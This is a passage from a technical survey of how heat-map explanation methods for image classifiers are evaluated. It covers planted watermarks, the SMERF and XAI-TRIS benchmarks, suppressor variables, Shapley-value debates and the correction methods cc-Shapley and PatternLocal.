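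They tried five manipulations: a watermark, a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, and a vertical stripe with either shifted colours or random noise. The mask is more secure for some of these than for others. To tell whether someone has darkened the centre of a photograph, it helps to compare the centre with its surroundings. The surroundings carry no information about the label by themselves and lie outside the mask, so a faithful heat map could lose points for marking them. (Such helper inputs are suppressors, which the next section covers.)

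Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at r = 0.5 and scored the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. Mass accuracy should have been close to 1, but none of the five explanation methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for pixels, did best, averaging 0.69 (1.7 times the chance level) with masks that covered 40% of the image. As networks became more accurate during training, and so more reliant on the manipulation, only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose clearly.

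Raising r makes the birds useful again, so the mark should no longer receive all the relevance. Shapley values give a lower limit for the mark's share. For a perfect network, adding the mark first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Adding it after the birds raises accuracy from at most r to 1, a gain of at least 1 − r. The average of these two gains is at least (1.5 − r) ÷ 2. Dividing by the total gain of 0.5 shows that the mark's share should be at least 1.5 − r, which is 1.0 at r = 0.5 and 0.7 at r = 0.8. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, but its scores for the other manipulations showed no such trend.

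The methods often detected a watermark's influence more easily when the watermark was present than when its absence caused the answer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch and then often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the cause from these images because they contained no patch to mark.

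### Rules about several objects

Zhou and colleagues' networks depend on one manipulation, but *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces a benchmark, SMERF, in which the label can depend on several objects. Its main images are black, measure 64×64 pixels, and contain up to three white objects at random positions: the letter A or B, a 10×10 box and a 4×4 box. These objects can be combined in 12 ways, and each of seven rules assigns labels to some or all of the combinations.

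Two rules are simple. One depends on whether the large box is present, and the other on whether the letter is A or B. The other five involve several objects. One of them works as follows:

- If the large box is present, the answer is 1 if the small box is also present and 0 otherwise.
- If the large box is absent, the answer is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of every combination, and accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%. They could also generate images that differed in a single object, to check which objects changed the answer.

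They measured mass accuracy separately on the relevant and irrelevant objects, and counted a score above 0.5 on the relevant ones as success. IoU would have missed some errors. In one of their examples, a map gives each pixel of the relevant object a value of 1 and each pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8. If only the highest-valued pixels are kept, as many as the relevant object contains, IoU is perfect even though the irrelevant object holds 24% of the map's relevance.

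With the simple rules, most methods averaged above 0.5, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. With the complex rules, every method's average dropped, in most cases to below 0.5. For the conditional rule above, 13 of 15 methods did worst on images with the large box and the letter B but no small box. Most of them put more relevance on the letter than on the box, even though the letter doesn't affect the answer in these images.

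Marking the letter B when the large box is present may not always be an error in the map. The accuracy check establishes which answers the network gives, but a network can reach those answers in several ways. It could first add up evidence for the letter and then cancel that evidence because the box is present. A heat map that showed both steps would lose points for marking the letter.

The black background probably helped the methods that did well. Like several of the others, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies by the pixel's value, which is zero for black, so all the relevance falls on the white objects, whatever the network has learned. If both boxes and no letter are present, using the image itself as a heat map would put 100/116 of the total on the large box, giving a mass accuracy of 0.86 without any network. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs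 of baseball stadiums, every method's worst score was far below 0.5, even for the simple rules.

### The same watermark in three training sets

A bright object on a dark background is conspicuous as well as informative, so these tests can't show which property attracted the relevance. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated the two by training networks on the same photographs with different placements of the same watermark. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128×128 pixels, and a translucent logo with text. There were three training settings:

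- In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was evidence for "dog".
- In the balanced setting, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the no-watermark setting, no training image had it.

For each setting, Clark and colleagues trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five splits of the data and five random starting points. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks as their training images, but only 0.79 when the watermarks were balanced, so they had learned to use the mark. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on all three kinds of test set.

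The researchers then made two versions of every test image, with and without the watermark, and computed heat maps for both. Their score is the average relevance of a watermark pixel divided by the average relevance of a pixel in the whole image. This equals mass accuracy divided by the chance level (K ÷ N), so an uninformative map scores 1. The watermark has 1,983 pixels, which makes the chance level 0.12.

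If heat maps mainly showed what the networks had learned, the confounded networks should have stood out. The table gives the mean scores for dog images with the watermark in a fixed position. Each cell lists the score for the version with the mark, then the score for the version without it.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.36 / 1.04 | 1.21 / 1.01 | 1.72 / 1.24 |
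| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 / 1.11 | 1.64 / 1.04 | 2.31 / 1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 / 1.11 | 1.63 / 1.04 | 2.26 / 1.19 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.84 / 1.15 | 1.65 / 1.06 | 2.17 / 1.21 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 1.94 / 1.00 | 1.62 / 0.97 | 2.87 / 1.15 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.58 / 1.05 | 1.58 / 1.05 | 1.58 / 1.05 |

Every method gave the watermark extra relevance in every setting, and the highest scores came from networks trained without it. For Integrated Gradients, the confounded networks' score of 1.80 corresponds to a mass accuracy of 0.22. This is above the chance level of 0.12, but only slightly above the 0.20 for the balanced networks and the 0.19 for the edge filter.

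Across the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in scores, while the training setting explained only 2% to 3%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because explained variance grows with the square of a difference. For Integrated Gradients on the dog images, adding the watermark raised the score by about 0.65 on average, and making it informative raised the score by about 0.12, a ratio of between 5 and 6 to 1 rather than 35 to 1. The heat maps contain some information about what the network learned, but far too little to read from a single map.

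The scores in the no-watermark setting are harder to interpret because the mark can affect these networks' output even though they can't have learned anything from it. Their performance fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had watermarks, so the mark evidently disturbed some predictions, and a faithful heat map should show that. Similarly, *ICON decomposition* (2026) found that the early layers of networks that classify skin lesions encoded an artificial microscope-lens effect even when it was absent from the training data.

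Clark and colleagues want heat maps to help people find informative features, which requires more than faithfulness. If faithfulness is the only requirement, the balanced networks are the better comparison, because their performance hardly depended on the watermark. But these networks may still have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the image of the animal behind it.

### Brightness or edges

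To find out what made the watermark conspicuous, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 meant the brightest colour and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks performed about as well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε rule gave the watermarked area less relevance when the mark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced settings. Deconvolution and LRP with the αβ rule still gave the area more relevance when the mark was present, as an edge filter does.

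The formula for Integrated Gradients helps explain this reversal. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9, its neighbour has 0.5, and their average gradients are equally strong. With a baseline of zero, the watermark pixel gets 1.8 times its neighbour's relevance. After inversion the values are 0.1 and 0.5, so it gets only a fifth of its neighbour's relevance. For this method, much of what Clark and colleagues call salience is distance from the baseline, which a tester can change. A different baseline raised the method's scores in CLEVR-XAI and might reduce the effect here.

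A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. The shortcut was stronger here, and the scores of networks trained with darker animals and brighter vehicles dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. But in every training setting, all the methods except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more relevance in brightened images and less in darkened ones.

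These results come from small convolutional networks and from methods run at their default settings. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or plain gradients, and there is evidence that these two methods don't always highlight a conspicuous mark. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained with a white 5×5 marker in the corner of every car image and no cat image. On marked images, the strongest pixel fell on the marker 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM, but it rarely did for a network trained without the marker. The marker always indicated the correct class, whereas Clark and colleagues' watermark did so only 80% of the time and competed with the animals themselves as a cue.

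Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, also found that training matters. They watermarked varying shares of the zebra images in a training set of horses and zebras, but always tested on the same fully watermarked images, so the mark was equally conspicuous in every test. Once 15% of the zebra images had watermarks, LRP clearly ranked the watermark among the most relevant of 12 image segments. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3, although removing the watermarks from the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

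### Control models

A high score on a planted mark is hard to interpret without a control model, a network of the same design for which the mark is uninformative. The tester computes heat maps of the same marked images for both networks and reports the difference. Zhou and colleagues recommend first testing an explanation method on networks that are guaranteed to use a known feature. This test shows whether the method can find a mark, but a control model is still needed to check whether the method would highlight the mark even when it is uninformative.

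The idea is older than the 2026 experiment. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared heat maps between pairs of networks and found that some methods were more prone to false positives than others. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a way to check whether each network relied on the mark without using heat maps. They took images that the network didn't assign to the mark's class, added the mark, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the mark if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as a control if it happened less than 10% of the time.

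In tests on networks verified this way, heat maps could reveal a visible mark that the tester already knew about, but they also raised false alarms for networks that didn't rely on the mark. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people notice that a network depended on the mark if they hadn't been told about it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that explanations contain significant information about a network's reliance on a planted mark even if nobody knows the mark in advance. The two findings are compatible because the difference between confounded and balanced networks in the watermark experiment was small but statistically clear over 1,440 test images. A program that compares many maps could detect it even if a person looking at a few could not.

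### Edited regions as ground truth

Photographs altered by AI seem to come with a ready-made mask, since the editing tool was instructed to change a particular region. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues examined this kind of ground truth. They had trained a detector to recognise product photographs generated entirely by AI, and used 368 locally edited photographs as a further test.

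The tools sometimes changed pixels outside the mask. For edits by GPT models, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside it, compared with 0.19% for Bria. The detector flagged only 142 of the 368 photographs as fake. When it misses an edit, there is little reason to expect a faithful heat map to mark the edited region.

Conspicuousness also affected these scores. On 200 of the photographs, an edge filter that never used the detector scored 65.0% in the pointing game, the highest of the maps available for every image. A fixed blob in the centre scored 56.0%. The best real explanation method, which blurs one area at a time and records the change in the detector's output, scored 60.5%. A random map scored only 7.5%, so a tester who used it as the only baseline would have concluded that the method worked very well.

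Kuturin and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how much the detector's score fell. The edge filter and the centre blob were not demonstrably better than a random map on this test. One of the researchers' own methods was, although it overlapped with the edits less than the random map did. The results of this test can depend on how the regions are hidden. On an earlier detector, using the average colour instead of a blur reversed the results for a whole family of methods.

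### Parts, edges and second cues

Even a network that relies entirely on a planted mark may not use all of it. The watermark in Zhou and colleagues' study consists of "IMG" in white and four random digits in black. The letters alone are enough to recognise it, so a faithful map might leave the digits blank, which would lower its IoU but not its mass accuracy.

The network may also rely on the mark's edge, so a faithful map can highlight pixels just outside the mark. Hinns and Martens widened their masks by two pixels, partly because the heat maps tended to highlight the edges of segments. Like the contours around Lee and colleagues' shapes, this margin raises the chance level proportionally more for small marks.

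A second cue is a more serious problem because it can make the whole mask wrong. In an earlier benchmark, the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird, and its designers treated the background as the ground truth. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures was also highly accurate on the animals alone. Even removing the animal doesn't isolate the background, because the shape of the hole still identifies the animal.

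Reassigning the labels removes cues that were in the original photographs, but not cues that the tester adds along with the mark. Kuturin and colleagues' real photographs were WebP files and their generated ones were JPEGs. An early detector scored 0.9999 out of 1, but only 0.7254 after they converted the generated test images to WebP, because it had mostly learned to tell the file formats apart. The same could happen in a watermark test if the tester re-saved only the marked images. Compression traces across the whole picture would then indicate the label, and a network could exceed Zhou and colleagues' accuracy limit without using the watermark.

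## XAI-TRIS and pixels defined by statistical association

A suppressor, such as the surroundings in the photographs with a darkened centre, is an input that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in other inputs. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024) introduces a benchmark that deliberately includes suppressors. Its masks mark a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or the designers tied it to the label by construction. Under this rule, assigning relevance to a pure suppressor is an error, even if the network needs the suppressor to get the answer right.

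### T and L shapes on noise

Each image measures 64×64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. The classifier has to solve one of four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The program adds the shape to the background.
- The multiplicative task uses the same two positions, but the shape changes the strength of the noise instead of adding brightness.
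- In the rigid task, a single T or L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes in fixed positions, and each shape is either added to the background or subtracted from it. Equal signs mean one class and opposite signs the other.

There are also three backgrounds: white noise with independent pixels, the same noise heavily blurred, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. This makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network on them, and considered a task learned only if test accuracy was at least 80%. They then compared 16 explanation methods with four baselines that don't use the model, including random maps and edge filters.

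The blurring creates the suppressors. It spreads each random value over many neighbouring pixels, so a pixel just outside the T has nearly the same noise as a pixel just inside it. A model can subtract the outside pixel from the inside one to cancel most of this noise, which makes the T easier to detect.

### How the mask is formed

Before adding a shape, the program softens its edges with a Gaussian blur that has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. A Gaussian never reaches zero, so the blurred shape technically covers the entire image. Clark and colleagues therefore set every value below 5% of the maximum to zero, and the mask consists of the remaining nonzero pixels.

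Two pixels outside a long straight edge, the blurred shape still has about 15% of its maximum strength, but three pixels outside it has only about 4.5%, so the cut-off leaves a rim two pixels wide. The shape consists of four 8×8 blocks, or 256 pixels, and the rim brings the mask to roughly 430. In the rigid task the blocks are only 4 pixels wide, so the rim more than doubles the area.

In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask covers the positions of both shapes, although each image contains only one. A network can recognise an image of the first class from the T at the top left or, equally well, from the absence of an L at the bottom right. An explanation that marks the empty corner as relevant is therefore correct. Zhou and colleagues marked the areas of both possible manipulations for the same reason.

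This logic doesn't work for the rigid task, because when an image contains a T, the missing L has no particular position. The mask therefore covers only the T. The XOR task doesn't have this problem because both shapes are always present.

Marking both positions also doubles the chance level, from about 10% of the image to about 21%.

### The transport distance

*XAI-TRIS* (2023), the first version of the paper, had two metrics. One is rank accuracy, under the name precision. The other is the earth mover's distance, which treats relevance as earth that someone has to shovel onto the mask. The tester takes absolute values, scales map and mask to the same total of 1, and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other. Moving an amount m over a distance of r pixels costs m × r. The score is

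transport score = 1 − (lowest total cost ÷ longest distance between two pixels in the image).

A network may use only some of the informative pixels, for example the T's position and not the L's. In *EXACT*, a platform that collects such benchmarks, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) state that this must count as equally correct, but concede that the two metrics don't fully treat it that way. A row of 12 pixels shows how far they fall short. The mask covers pixels 2–4 and 9–11, like the positions of two shapes, and the longest distance is 11.

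| Heat map | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy (ties broken at random) | Transport score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both positions, evenly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the end pixels of both positions | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Only the first position | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| All 12 pixels, evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Only the pixels next to the two positions | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The transport score penalizes outlines only slightly, because the relevance has to move only about a pixel to fill the interior. For the map of the first position, half the relevance has to move 7 pixels, an average of 3.5 pixels overall, which lowers the score to 0.68. This map would be exactly right for a network that checks only one position, yet it gets the lowest score, below a map with no information and a map that misses the mask completely.

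The journal version added mass accuracy, which gives all three maps inside the mask a perfect score. The transport score still usefully distinguishes a near miss from relevance in a far corner, but it is a poor test for the two tasks whose masks include a second position far from the first.

### What the methods scored

The explanation methods often did not perform significantly better than random maps and edge filters. On some tasks with blurred backgrounds, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods. Explanations also differed greatly between the three types of model, even when the models had learned the same task.

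The edge filter succeeds because blurring removes the sharp edges from the noise, so almost the only edges left in the image belong to the shape. The filter responds to both sides of an edge, and many of its responses outside the shape fall within the mask's two-pixel rim and count as hits. It has no such advantage on white noise or photographs, which have edges everywhere.

A low score on a blurred background may mean that the explanation method marked pixels the network doesn't use, or that it correctly marked neighbouring pixels the network uses to cancel the noise. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases. Score differences between models are ambiguous in the same way, because a linear model and a convolutional network may solve the task with different pixels, but their explanations are scored against the same mask, which comes from the data.

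### Why a model needs an uninformative input

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the simplest case. Let s be the signal that determines the class and d an unrelated disturbance, such as the lighting. The model sees two inputs:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

Subtracting x2 from x1 gives (s + d) − d = s, so the model recovers the signal perfectly with a weight of 1 on x1 and −1 on x2. It can't do this without x2, even though x2 is independent of s.

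For example, let s and d each be −1 or 1 with equal probability. Then x1 is 0 half the time and 2 or −2 otherwise. A model given only x1 is always right when x1 is 2 or −2 and right half the time when x1 is 0, so its overall accuracy is 75%. A model given only x2 is right 50% of the time, and a model given both is always right.

When s = 1 and d = −1, x1 is 0 and x2 is −1, so the model outputs 0 − (−1) = 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each input by its weight, which gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, so all the relevance falls on the suppressor, x2. If the mask contains only x1, as the association rule requires, the mass accuracy is 0, even though the attributions describe the model's arithmetic exactly.

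An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), used this structure in 8×8 images. The signal appears as two blobs on the left side, and a disturbance unrelated to the class appears as two blobs along the top. The patterns overlap in the top left corner, which corresponds to x1. The top right blob corresponds to x2. It is conspicuous and useful for removing the disturbance from the corner, but it lies outside the mask.

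These cases can arise even with a well-trained model and a well-chosen method. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed a two-input problem of this kind mathematically and showed that many popular methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and versions of the Shapley value, give the suppressor relevance. For linear models, plain gradients and LRP reduce to the weights, so they also give it relevance.

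### The case against marking suppressors

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, generalize the rule behind the masks into a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. They consider the property necessary but not sufficient for what people usually want from an explanation.

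Their medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual. If an explanation marks age as important, a doctor may wrongly conclude that older people are at greater risk, and a researcher looking for causes may mistakenly start investigating age. The explanation can also mislead someone who wants to change the outcome, because changing a suppressor such as age can alter the model's output without altering the disease.

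Relevance assigned to a protected attribute is also easy to misread. A hiring model could give sex a weight to remove its influence from another feature, and an explanation that marks sex as relevant would look like evidence of discrimination. In the watermark study, Clark and colleagues make a similar point about models that predict reoffending, where including race or sex solely to remove its influence may be desirable.

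Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model uses the suppressor at all. In one of their examples, the optimal model removes the disturbance completely, so its output is statistically independent of the suppressor. Intervening on the suppressor would not change the output either.

That last claim depends on what the intervention changes. If x2 measures the lighting and someone turns up the lamp, x1 and x2 rise together and the output, x1 − x2, stays the same. If someone edits only pixel x2 in the image file, x1 stays the same and the output changes by the full amount of the edit. Heat maps score pixels and most faithfulness tests edit them, so editing the pixel is the natural intervention for a claim about the network. Changing the lamp is more useful for a claim about the photographed scene.

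Faithfulness tests therefore rate the suppressor as important. In the example, removing x2 lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. Haufe and colleagues consider this a weakness of the tests, which, like the explanation methods, don't account for how the data arose, but someone who wants to know what the network depends on would see it as confirmation that the method was right.

### True to the model or true to the data

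The debate about Shapley values contains the clearest statement of the opposing view. To calculate a feature's contribution, one has to decide what the model would output if some of the other features were unknown. The interventional version fills in the unknown features at random, regardless of the known ones, while the observational version uses values that fit the known ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right way to define dropping a feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the application. They call the interventional version true to the model, because it gives relevance only to features the model uses, and the observational version true to the data, because it spreads relevance over correlated features.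 They consider the interventional version "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI".

They illustrate the difference with health records of 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but was not given body mass index. The interventional values for body mass index were zero, but the observational values were not, because body mass index is correlated with features the model received.

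Their main argument for being true to the model is a rejected loan application. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and replaced the top-ranked features one after another with the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This had to happen, because the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is

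weight × (feature's value − feature's average),

which is exactly how much the output changes when the average replaces the value. The experiment is a fair illustration of what the applicant needs to know about the bank's model. It doesn't show that the applicant would become more likely to repay the loan, which is the difference that Haufe and colleagues care about.

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of these genes than the interventional one, because the model had often picked one gene from a correlated group and ignored the rest, while a biologist wants to know about the whole group. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends the interventional version for explaining a model and the observational version for exploring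 data.

Being true to the data in this sense still doesn't satisfy the association property. The table applies both versions to the earlier case, with x1 = 0, x2 = −1 and an output of 1. The last row shows how much each input changes the best prediction of s when only that input is known.

| Measure | x1 | x2 (suppressor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | 1 |
| Observational Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
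| Each input on its own | 0 | 0 |

The interventional calculation also has a practical weakness, because it combines x1 = 2 with x2 = −1, a pair that can't occur in the data. The model outputs 3 for this pair, although s is never greater than 1. A complicated network might behave unpredictably on such inputs.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for instance to remove the others, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. Clark and colleagues likewise say in *XAI-TRIS* that a good method should distinguish suppressors from informative features and ideally tell the user which is which. Such a method would settle most of the dispute, since a doctor could see that the model uses age, but only as a correction. A binary mask can't score such an explanation, because it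 has one value for informative pixels and one for everything else.

An association mask suits benchmark questions about the data. If the question is whether a heat map describes the network, relevance on a suppressor is a false positive only when the network doesn't use that suppressor. The XAI-TRIS tasks with white noise are therefore the safer test of faithfulness, because the noise outside the shape is unrelated to the noise inside it.

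### Why one variable at a time is not enough

The association property has a problem of its own, which comes from within the same research group. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that features can be informative together without being informative separately. Let x1 and x2 each be −1 or 1 at random, and let the target be their product. Knowing x1 alone leaves the target a coin toss, and so does knowing x2 alone, but together they determine it. (The paper prints the example with the values 0 and 1, for which each variable is informative on its own. With −1 and 1 the argument holds.)

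The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has this structure. The T is as likely to be added as subtracted in both classes, so no pixel of the T is associated with the label by itself, and the same is true of the L. Under a strict reading of the association property, the mask would be empty and every mark on either shape would be a false positive. Clark and colleagues describe their XOR mask as equivalent to one based on statistical dependence, but this is true only if the pixels are considered jointly. The mask is justified by the other half of their rule, that the designers tied the shapes to the label by construction.

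However, any rule that counts the XOR shapes as relevant because their pixels are jointly informative must also count the suppressor x2, which is informative once x1 is known. Martin and Haufe conclude that statistics alone can't separate the two cases, and that one needs to know what causes what.

Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. By their formula, a patient with a glucose value of 135 has about a 98% probability of diabetes after eating 40 units of carbohydrate and about 2% after eating 90, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative relevance, as if it protected against diabetes.

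cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, changes one step of the calculation. When it measures the importance of breakfast in the context of glucose, it doesn't ask what breakfast reveals among patients who happened to have a reading of 135. It asks what breakfast would reveal if someone had set the glucose to 135 from outside. Such a reading would no longer depend on either diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast reveals nothing and gets a value of zero. Glucose keeps its relevance, including the part that becomes visible only after correcting for breakfast.

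In the example with x1 = 0 and x2 = −1, the method gives 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2, assuming that x2 is the source of the disturbance in x1. For the product of two random signs, it gives relevance to both. It therefore handles both cases, while a one-variable rule and an ordinary Shapley value each get one of them wrong.

cc-Shapley can't yet supply masks for images. The number of contexts doubles with each added feature, and each context requires newly trained models, which is infeasible for 4,096 pixels. The method also needs a causal diagram in which each variable has a fixed meaning. Martin and Haufe note that this typically isn't true of images, where the same pixel may show a wheel in one photograph and the sky in the next. cc-Shapley also measures how well features predict the actual outcome, so it describes the prediction problem rather than any particular network.

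### A method that removes suppressors from heat maps

Gjølbye and colleagues take a more practical route with PatternLocal, which corrects an existing explanation. It works in three steps:

1. LIME or a similar method fits a simple linear model that imitates the network near the image in question.
2. PatternLocal applies this linear model to the training images and gives more weight to those that resemble the image.
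3. For each pixel or segment, it measures how strongly the value varies together with the linear model's output. This covariance, divided by the variance of the output, is the new relevance.

In the two-input case, the output is x1 − x2 = s. Since x2 is independent of s, its covariance with the output is zero and it disappears from the map, while x1 stays. Gjølbye and colleagues use the output of the imitation rather than the true label in the last step, because using the label would explain the task and not the model. This safeguard matters because correlating each pixel with the label could satisfy the association property without any model.

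They also derive a relevance of zero for a suppressor in an XOR problem. The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it is exact only if the neighbourhood in step 2 is very wide. In their simulation, the suppressor's relevance was almost zero, whereas LIME, plain gradients and a version of SHAP gave it substantial relevance.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the XOR task and in the rigid task with white noise. As Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white noise with blurred noise in the XOR task, every other method got worse and PatternLocal stayed stable, as expected if it removes suppressors. In the rigid task with a blurred background, PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods but no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse.

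The results on brain scans are weaker. The data consist of 7,500 slices with artificial lesions, round in one class and irregular in the other. The table gives scores for complete maps and for maps reduced to the parts with values above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Transport score, complete | Transport score, strongest parts | Mass accuracy, complete | Mass accuracy, strongest parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
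| PatternLocal | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With complete maps, PatternLocal does worse than the edge filter. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect this is because of the many moderately relevant segments, and prefer to compare only the strongest parts of the maps. In that comparison, PatternLocal has the best transport score, but it only equals the score Integrated Gradients achieved with complete maps, and its mass accuracy is well below that of Integrated Gradients. The mass accuracy of Integrated Gradients varies greatly from slice to slice, because its few strongest pixels tend to be either right or completely wrong. PatternLocal clearly improves on LIME, which is the relevant comparison because PatternLocal corrects LIME's maps.

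Tuning against the masks may also have helped, as it did in CLEVR-XAI. For every task and noise level, Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials to find the best settings, judged by the transport distance to the masks of separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and plain gradients had none.

### Shapes on "Where's Waldo?" scenes

Domeniconi and colleagues take a firmer position on backgrounds than the XAI-TRIS group. Their 2026 benchmark places a filled or hollow circle, square or triangle on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position are random, and all six classes use the same backgrounds. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new scenes. Since the background doesn't predict the class, Domeniconi and colleagues write that including it in a heat map is "definitely an error".

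High accuracy on new scenes shows that the networks didn't learn a shortcut from the background, but it doesn't follow that they ignored the background. The suppressor x2 predicts nothing on its own, yet a perfect model depends on it.

The main issue here is probably finding the shape rather than subtracting noise, because a shape that covers the scene hides the disturbance instead of mixing with it. The shape's colour is random, so a single pixel's colour gives almost no information about the class, and the network has to find where the colour changes. These edges also depend on the background next to the shape, which is why Lee and colleagues added a margin to their masks.

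The hollow shapes are an even clearer counterexample. A filled and a hollow circle can have the same outline and differ only in whether the inside shows the circle's colour or the background, so a network has to use the pixels inside to tell them apart. If the mask covers only the drawn line, a faithful heat map scores lower for marking the evidence that the circle is hollow. The XAI-TRIS masks include an empty corner because a shape could have been there. By the same reasoning, the mask should include the empty inside of a hollow circle.

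The association rule doesn't support the claim either. Because colours and positions are random, hardly any single pixel is associated with the class, whether it belongs to a shape or to the scene. Like the XOR mask, this mask is based on the designers' knowledge of what they drew. Domeniconi and colleagues also say in their introduction that a heat map should reflect the model's predictions rather than what a user expects to see, which is the standard of being true to the model. By that standard, it is correct to mark background that the network uses. The claim does hold, however, for background that makes no difference to the network, such as a figure in a far corner of the scene, and both sides of the dispute would call relevance there an error.

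A direct test would change the background but not the shape. Given the 99% accuracy, replacing the whole background with another should rarely change the model's answer. Filling a hollow circle with the circle's own colour should change the answer nearly every time, because the picture then shows a filled circle.

Domeniconi and colleagues used the masks to rank heat maps and also to choose among automatic metrics that need no ground truth. Their own metric, ARCC, combines a pixel-removal test, which blurs out pixels in order of relevance, with measures of a heat map's stability and compactness. On the *Where's Waldo?* scenes, ARCC agreed with the masks better than any other metric, including the pixel-removal test alone. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and the pixel-removal test did about equally well.

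## Networks built so that the relevant pixels are known

A tester who controls the images still does not control what the network learns from them. Domeniconi and colleagues infer from accuracies of about 99% that their networks' decisions match the masks. *AttributionLab* gives a small counterexample to this kind of inference, using a network trained on two images, one per class, each with a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When it was shown the objects separately, it was right every time for the edge objects but only half the time for the central ones, so it had ignored the centre. Because the network had only two training images, the result shows that such shortcuts are possible but does not show that they are common.

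To ensure that the relevant pixels are known, the designers of these networks skip training and set every weight by hand. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) distinguishes between ground truth extracted from synthetic data and ground truth extracted from an interpretable model. A network with hand-set weights is an interpretable model.

### A network that counts colours

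In the main task, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. About half the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, keep the background colour. The class is the patch colour with the most pixels.

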